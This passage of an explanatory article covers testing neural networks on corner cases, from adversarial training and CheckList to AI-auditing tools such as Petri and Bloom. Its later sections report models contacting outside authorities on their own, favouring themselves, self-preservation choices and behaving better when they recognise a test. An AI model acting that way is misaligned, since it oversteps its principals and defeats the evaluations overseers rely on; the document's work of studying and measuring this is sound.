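so g is about −3.4 points. The same calculation gives −3.6 for the SVHN network. SUNTest's images therefore seem to have made both networks worse at their ordinary task. The estimate assumes that the adversarial images in each mixture were equally difficult, which can't be exactly right, because for one digit network the calculation gives a gain larger than its entire error rate.

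A large gain can also leave most failures unfixed. In another of the study's experiments, the two digit-recognition networks misread at least 99.8% of a set containing only adversarial images. If they started with similar error rates here, their gains of 25 and 33 percentage points would still leave them misreading at least two thirds of such images.

The two studies also rank the older tools differently. ADAPT's images improved robustness more than DLFuzz's in Wang's comparison, but DLFuzz did better overall in Guo's. In each study, the researchers' own tool came first. The best generator for retraining seems to depend on the time limit, the number of seeds and the attacks used for evaluation.

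### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training is the most thoroughly studied way to train on generated failures. Instead of adding a fixed set of images once, it makes new attacks throughout training. The aim is to find weights θ that minimise the average worst-case cost:

min over θ of (1/n) · Σᵢ max over x′ᵢ of J(θ, x′ᵢ, yᵢ), where ‖x′ᵢ − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε

For each training image xᵢ, the inner step looks for the altered image x′ᵢ within distance ε that gives the highest loss. The outer step adjusts the weights to lower the loss on these altered images. The next attack targets the new weights, so the network can't just memorise the old ones. With ten gradient steps per attack, training takes roughly 11 times as much computation as ordinary training.

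*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that, in a simple setting, a classifier can't have both the best ordinary accuracy and the best accuracy under attack. To see how this can happen, consider an invented example in which each image has a label of +1 or −1. One feature is also either +1 or −1 and matches the label 95% of the time. Each of 100 weaker features equals 0.2 times the label plus independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

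A classifier that uses the average of the weak features is right about 97.7% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses the strong feature. But if an attacker can shift every feature by 0.4, the first classifier's accuracy falls to about 2.3%, because the shift usually reverses the sign of the average. The shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, so the second classifier's accuracy stays at 95%. Training for the worst case therefore favours the classifier with the lower ordinary accuracy.

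Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide the error under attack into two parts:

error under attack = ordinary error + boundary error

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that a permitted change can cause it to misclassify. The TRADES training method lets developers choose how much of one kind of error to accept to reduce the other. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a single setting controls a similar tradeoff. Raising it lowered ordinary accuracy and raised accuracy under attack for both CIFAR-10 networks tested.

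Adversarial training still lowers ordinary accuracy substantially. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained networks from 2018 to 2024 with published results for ordinarily trained ones. The last column shows the average difference in ordinary accuracy from an ordinarily trained network of the same or a related design.

| Dataset and permitted change | Networks | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Difference in points |
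|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, total distance of 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 |

About half of the comparisons use a related design because no result was available for the exact one. The CIFAR-100 difference shrinks to 14.0 points when only exact matches are counted. Other differences in training may also affect the figures. Even so, only two networks beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

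The averages include many older networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network in the comparison reached 93.6% accuracy on ordinary images and 75.3% under attack, so its ordinary error was 6.4% and its boundary error about 18.3%.

Whether the added robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on the use. Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, found that the harm to a robot's ordinary accuracy outweighed the gain in robustness by an order of magnitude. A malware detector that faces deliberate attacks every day might justify a greater loss of accuracy.

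These results concern small calculated changes, and rare inputs may not involve the same conflict. A network might learn to read barred sevens without losing any pattern that helps it read ordinary digits. *DILLEMA* (2025) uses language and diffusion models to alter images. On a dataset of driving scenes, retraining raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions from 85.3% to 88.8% on the original images and from 72.5% to 80.3% on the altered ones. *Generating Realistic, Diverse, and Fault-Revealing Inputs with Latent Space Interpolation* (2025) also reports higher accuracy on ordinary test images after retraining. Since retraining can help or hurt, developers have to measure performance on both ordinary and generated tests after each repair.

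### How to test a repair

Developers need to split the data before generating any images. They can take the seeds for repairing the model from the training data and keep other seeds for checking the result. All altered versions of a seed should stay on the same side of the split, and so should neighbouring frames from one drive. Developers should not use the ordinary test set to make training images.

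They also need a control network that gets the same extra training without the generated images. Almost any new network will do better on tests chosen because the old one failed them, and the control shows how much of the gain comes from this. Because random seeds alone can change a network's behaviour, it's better to train several copies of each. *GAN-enhanced Simulation-driven DNN Testing in Absence of Ground Truth* (2025) used ten retrained networks for each method in a study of Martian terrain. It measured them on the test set of an existing Mars dataset rather than on more generated images.

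The next table shows invented results for a network retrained on computer-drawn barred sevens. The real barred sevens come from people who contributed nothing to the training data.

| Test images | Old network | Control | Retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barred sevens used for retraining | 0% | 6% | 99% |
| New barred sevens from the same program | 3% | 5% | 96% |
| Barred sevens from a different program | 5% | 6% | 62% |
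| 300 real barred sevens | 4% | 5% | 55% |
| Ordinary digits | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% |

The network has mostly learned how one program draws the bar, and it still misreads nearly half of the real examples. A developer who looked only at the second row would miss this and think the problem was almost solved. With 300 real examples, the standard error is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain the gap.

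The last row may matter even more. If one digit in 10,000 is a barred seven, a million digits include 100 of them. The repair prevents about 51 errors on those but causes about 2,000 new ones on ordinary digits. The developer should accept it only if misreading a barred seven is at least about 40 times as harmful as misreading an ordinary digit.

Repeated repairs can also make the test data a less reliable measure of the network. RobOT's procedure generates tests and retrains the network until its accuracy on a separate validation set of adversarial images reaches a target. After many rounds, a network may pass partly by luck, because each round is another chance to reach the target. Developers therefore need a final test set that they don't use until they have finished the repairs.

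## How are corner cases tested in language models and agents?

Most research on generating tests concerns images. For language models, which take text as input, two requests are "nearly identical" if they ask for the same thing, however different the wording. The survey's premise then becomes that a model may give different answers to two requests with the same meaning. The number of changed characters is a poor guide to meaning. Replacing "after" with "before" in "Is it unhealthy to eat after 10pm?" changes the question, while a complete rewording may not.

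### Sensitivity to rewording

Much of the early evidence concerns prompt layout. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) gave several models 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, varying only formatting details such as capital letters, spaces and the punctuation between a heading and its text. They tried ten formats per task and measured the difference in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest was 76 points, for the open model LLaMA-2-13B.

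Some spread would appear even if all the formats were equally good, because the best and worst of ten results are rarely equal. With 1,000 questions per format, chance alone would produce a spread of at most about five points on average. Chance can't explain a spread of 76 points, or the spreads of at least 15 points that a fifth of the tasks had in every LLaMA-2 setting.

The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other model led by at least two points in another format.

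These models are now old, and the scoring method may have exaggerated the problem. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared the probabilities that a model assigned to the permitted answers and counted the most probable one as its choice. They also checked whether the model's reply began with the expected answer, which gave even larger spreads. Under that method, a model that correctly replied "the second option" could lose the point because the scoring program accepted only the letter B. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the reported sensitivity to these two kinds of scoring. They tested seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks, and concluded that modern models are more robust to prompt changes than researchers had believed.

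Whether this is a fault of the model depends on how the answer is used. A person will understand "the second option", but a program that expects a single letter may be unable to parse it. A developer building such a program should therefore count the reply as a failure, even though it identifies the correct option.

*From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of OpenAI's models, argues that later models may no longer need carefully worded examples, but their behaviour can still depend on the requested output format, the order of turns in a conversation or the tools available. Accuracy can also stay the same from one prompt to another even when individual answers change, as in the experiment with restyled computer screens.

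Testers can also change the input without meaning to. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a study that sent over 1.35 million requests to ten models. The researchers collected one series of answers from Gemini 3 Flash through a client program that added its own context. These results correlated at only 0.70 with those from direct requests, so the researchers excluded the series from the main analysis and kept it as a control. Testers need to record the complete input, including anything their software adds, or they may blame the model for an effect of the software.

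### CheckList's three kinds of test

The survey recommends covering both major functions and corner cases. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy: Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with CheckList*, offer a practical way to do this for text. (The comparison of image classifiers cited earlier has the same main title but is a different paper.) CheckList is a table that the tester fills in. Its rows are abilities, such as understanding negation, coping with typing errors or following the order of events, and its columns are three kinds of test:

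- A minimum functionality test uses simple examples with known answers. A program that rates opinions should classify "I didn't love the food" as negative.
- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't matter. If a customer asks an airline to be the first to fly to Cuba, replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" shouldn't affect the rating.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the answer a certain way, if it moves at all. Adding "You are lame." to a complaint shouldn't make the rating more positive.

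The last two are metamorphic relations, so they work on unlabelled text. For the first kind, templates save a lot of writing. If a sentence has slots for a negation, a verb and a noun, then five negations, six verbs and ten nouns produce 300 labelled examples.

In late 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial services and two research models. The table gives failure rates for the services and for RoBERTa, the better of the research models.

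| Change or example | Kind of test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | Minimum functionality | 4.0% | 15.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| A different place name | Invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| An added insult | Directional expectation | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% | 13.2% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 7.2% |
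| "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." | Minimum functionality | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

RoBERTa's 94.8% accuracy on its usual benchmark did not reveal that it would fail on 30% of the sentences in the last row. That row is probably a corner case, since few people write about pilots that way, while the first row is plainly major function behaviour. The fourth row is harder to classify, because "I thought it would be awful, but it wasn't" is an ordinary thing to write in a review, yet all three commercial services nearly always got it wrong.

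CheckList sorts tests by ability rather than by how common the inputs are, so a tester who wants to know which failures matter still needs to estimate how often people write sentences like the ones that failed. As with fuzzed images, 300 failures from one template probably share a cause.

CheckList seems to help people who already test carefully. One team had tested its commercial model extensively, then found new, actionable bugs with CheckList. In another study, language-processing practitioners who used CheckList wrote more than twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who didn't.

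Researchers have since applied the same approach to general-purpose language models, as with the symbolic edits to logic puzzles in *Beyond Surface Forms*, described earlier. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak et al., 2025) applies software testing to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. In-context learning allows further invariance tests because a tester can alter the examples as well as the question.

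Free-form answers make these tests harder to score. The programs CheckList tested returned a label or a number, so a tester could compare two outputs directly. Two good replies to a request for travel advice rarely share the same wording, so testers increasingly use another language model to judge whether they give the same advice.

### Models that test other models

Language models can also write the tests. In Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), an open-source tool for examining a model's conduct, a model called the auditor invents a situation and another called the judge scores what happens. A test runs as follows:

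1. A person writes a seed instruction. Unlike a seed image, this is not itself an input to the tested model but a description of a situation to create, often about a paragraph long.
2. The auditor turns it into a scenario. It invents a user and writes a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. It can also provide simulated tools, such as email or a folder of files.
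3. The tested model, called the target, responds and uses the tools. The auditor plays the user and makes up the tools' results. If the conversation leads nowhere, it can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. The judge reads the transcript and scores it on a list of behaviours, such as deceiving the user.

In one set of experiments, Anthropic placed models inside fictional companies, gave them routine work such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. Some models contacted outside authorities on their own initiative. Anthropic then removed the wrongdoing from the scenario. In one version, the company dumped clean water into the ocean and the documents described this as safe, although staff also wrote about keeping it "under wraps". Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often.

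The models sometimes gave the same response even though the facts that should decide it had changed, which is the counterpart of excessive invariance in image networks. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that models respond partly to the structure of a story. Without the harmless version, a tester might have concluded that the models were reacting only to wrongdoing.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seed instructions, for a total of 181. Two auditors ran each instruction and three judges scored each transcript, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. Mitchell's *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (2026) reports that version 3.0 appeared in May 2026, when an independent nonprofit took over Petri's development. The current documentation, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, lists over 170 built-in seed instructions and 38 scored behaviours, with a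 default limit of 30 turns per conversation.

The average scores depend on how many of the seed instructions could bring out a given behaviour, a number Anthropic calls largely arbitrary, so they don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Comparisons between models tested on the same set of seeds are more informative. The seeds also still depend on people, because Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at varying ones that a person had supplied. A situation that nobody thinks of will therefore probably stay untested.

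Bloom, a companion tool to Petri, measures how often one behaviour occurs, whereas Petri looks for many kinds at once. Bloom works in four stages (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025): an agent studies a description of the behaviour, writes scenarios likely to bring it out, runs them against the target, and passes the transcripts to a judge. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of transcripts that the judge scores at 7 or more out of 10.

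A tester can choose how varied the scenarios are. With the diversity setting at 0.2, a set of 50 tests contains ten distinct scenarios and four variations of each, so it explores fewer situations than the total suggests. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, the current version built on Petri's framework, recommends citing results together with the full configuration, since a different configuration produces different tests.

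Gupta and colleagues tested whether Bloom can detect a behaviour by using system prompts to give models ten different quirks. They ran 50 conversations with each altered model and its ordinary counterpart. Bloom clearly distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one in nine of the ten pairs. The exception was a quirk of self-promotion, and a review of the transcripts showed that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often.

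This is essentially mutation testing, and it has the same weakness. A quirk that someone has written into a system prompt may be more obvious than one that arises in training. The team also compared four Claude models on their tendency to favour themselves when making decisions, and got the same ranking as the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

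### Do automatic scores agree with people?

All of these results depend on the judge. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched theirs most closely, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, where 1 means that both sets of scores rank the transcripts in the same order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75. With only 40 transcripts, the 95% interval for Opus 4.1's correlation runs from roughly 0.75 to 0.92. The team had also refined the judge's instructions by studying these two models' mistakes, which probably favours them.

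A high correlation doesn't guarantee a correct elicitation rate. If a judge always gives two points more than a person would, the order of the transcripts is unchanged and the correlation is perfect, but every transcript that a person would score at 5 or 6 counts as a case of the behaviour. Opus 4.1 and the human scorers agreed most consistently in the lowest range (1 to 3) and the highest (7 to 10), which is useful because the elicitation rate counts the transcripts in the highest range.

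Scores also vary between runs of the same judge and between different judges. When Anthropic had the same judge score a transcript twice in preliminary tests, the two sets of scores usually correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 tended to rate OpenAI's models as better behaved than other judges did, but its scores for other companies' models were closer to the other judges' scores. OpenAI's o4-mini was generally lenient and mostly gave scores of 1 or 10. Using several judges from different companies reduces the effect of any one judge's bias, but it doesn't remove mistakes they share.

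### Forecasting failures beyond the test

A test of a few hundred scenarios covers far fewer inputs than a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues use the most failure-prone inputs in a small test to forecast failures across a much larger number of inputs.

One of their experiments concerns ordinary deployment, in which developers adapt a model with a system prompt. They generated 100,000 such prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, then asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about its conduct. In one question, for example, the model had to decide whether to make worthwhile changes that would temporarily shut it down. For each system prompt, p is the probability that the model chooses the undesirable option. The method converts it into a score:

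ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a score falls roughly along a straight line:

ln(share of prompts above ψ) = a·ψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extends the line, so −ln p shrinks by about the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, a tester has tried 1,000 prompts. One in 100 gives a p of at least 1%, and one in 1,000 gives at least 5%.

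| Share of prompts | p is at least | −ln p | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 4.61 | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 3.00 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14% | 1.95 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 1.27 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 44% | 0.82 | Forecast |

Each value of −ln p is 0.65 times the one above it. If the pattern continues, about one prompt in 2.5 million will make the model choose the undesirable option more often than not, even though the tester would have seen no probability above 5% for that option during the test.

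Jones and colleagues used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. On individual questions, the forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores. Forecasts are more useful when no prompt in the sample raises the probability above 0.5, because an ordinary test would then find no failure. In those cases the advantage was smaller, with an average error of 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the simpler method. When the researchers averaged each prompt's results over ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

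Forecasts of how many prompts would cross the 0.5 threshold were much less accurate. The average error was 1.05 on a logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 11. If the forecast was one bad prompt in 100,000, the true rate could easily be one in 9,000 or one in a million. The simpler method was still far worse, with a typical error of a factor of more than 12,000.

A forecast that is too low may lead a developer to release an unsafe model. In separate experiments with harmful requests, the method underestimated the worst case 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

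The method relies on only ten scores, so a different sample can give a noticeably different forecast. Later prompts also have to resemble the tested ones, so a sample of sales and medical assistants can't be used to predict how the model would behave as, say, a military planner. Jones and colleagues note that searching directly for failures has problems too, since it may turn up inputs too rare ever to occur, or miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

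### What changes with agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by reading files, running programs or sending email. Its actions partly determine the results it receives next, so a test input is a sequence of events rather than a single image or question. A tester can set the first instruction but usually can't set the events that follow. If a tool could plausibly return four kinds of result at each of ten steps, more than a million sequences are possible.

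The same scenario can therefore end differently each time. Gupta and colleagues ran 50 scenarios five times each and found that scores varied little when a scenario's average was very high or very low, but a lot when it was in the middle. This is partly because scores that average close to 1 or 10 have little room to vary. But the scenarios in the middle also resemble near-boundary inputs, because a small difference in the conversation can decide the outcome. If an agent fails such a scenario half the time, a single run has a 50% chance of missing the failure, while five runs have about a 3% chance.

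The simulated environment can also be wrong. When Anthropic used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the auditor, the model confused itself with the target in about 10% of transcripts and made at least one malformed tool call in about 30%. Auditors may also fail to predict what a complicated program would do. If a simulated file's contents change each time the agent opens it, the agent's confused reaction isn't clearly a mistake.

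The choice of auditor affects the result even when the simulation is coherent. In one of Bloom's tests, the target was instructed to become steadily more enthusiastic. When GPT-5 ran the conversations, this target scored only about one point higher on average than the ordinary model. With the other auditors, the gap was about six points. A developer who used only GPT-5 would have concluded that the instruction had little effect.

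### When a model recognises the test

A capable language model, unlike an image classifier, may behave better because someone is testing it. It can work out from the details of a scenario that it isn't dealing with real users and then act more carefully than it otherwise would.

The effect on a measurement can be large. Suppose that an agent misbehaves in 10% of the scenarios it takes to be real and in none of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 60% of the tests, the measured rate is

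(1 − 0.6) × 10% = 4%

so the test understates the problem by more than half. If better scenarios reduced recognition to 30%, the measured rate would rise to 7% even though the agent itself was unchanged.

Generated scenarios contain many clues that they are tests. Some messages in Petri's transcripts had dates from 2024, before the tested models' training cutoff. Anthropic also found that, compared with real conversations, the auditor's messages used "curious" 233 times as often and contained 5.8 times as many questions each. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had already raised concerns about the model's awareness of being tested, and Anthropic expected Petri to slightly underestimate behaviours such as self-preservation, which it measures in the more extreme scenarios.

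Petri 2.0 uses two methods to try to keep models from recognizing that they are being tested. A classifier checks each of the auditor's moves and sends back any that seem implausible for rewriting, and Anthropic rewrote many seed instructions to add concrete detail. On Claude models, the rewritten seeds alone lowered the rate of recognition by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. Meridian Labs leaves the classifier off by default in the current version, so testers have to turn it on.

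These figures count only cases in which the model said it was being tested. Anthropic expects the changes to also reduce cases in which the model recognizes a test without saying so, but has no firm evidence of how much. Asking a model afterwards whether a transcript looks realistic isn't a reliable check either, because nobody knows how well calibrated models' answers are, as Anthropic points out in later work on realism.

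For most models, the rate of misaligned behaviour stayed about the same after these changes. Recognising the tests may have had little influence on behaviour, or the models may still have recognised them without saying so. Some evidence also suggests that the new scenarios were weaker tests. Several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but when Anthropic read the transcripts, it found that some had overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it now appeared later and among more routine material. A tester who looked only at the scores could mistake this for better behaviour.

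Petri 3.0 has an add-on called Dish that replaces much of the invented environment with a real one. The target runs inside the same software as in normal use, with its real system prompt and tools, and the auditor plays only the human user. Meridian Labs argues that this leaves fewer artificial details for the target to notice and brings its behaviour closer to that of the deployed agent.

Realistic surroundings can't fully prevent an agent from suspecting that a corner case is a test. Anthropic separates clues in the environment, such as an odd file name, from clues in the task, such as unusual authority or contradictory goals. A tester can usually correct an odd file name. But if a test is meant to show what an agent does when it unexpectedly gains access to confidential files, the unexpected access has to stay in, and it may be what makes the agent suspicious. Rarer situations may look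 more like tests, so the results are likely to be least reliable for the cases that testers have the fewest other ways to observe.
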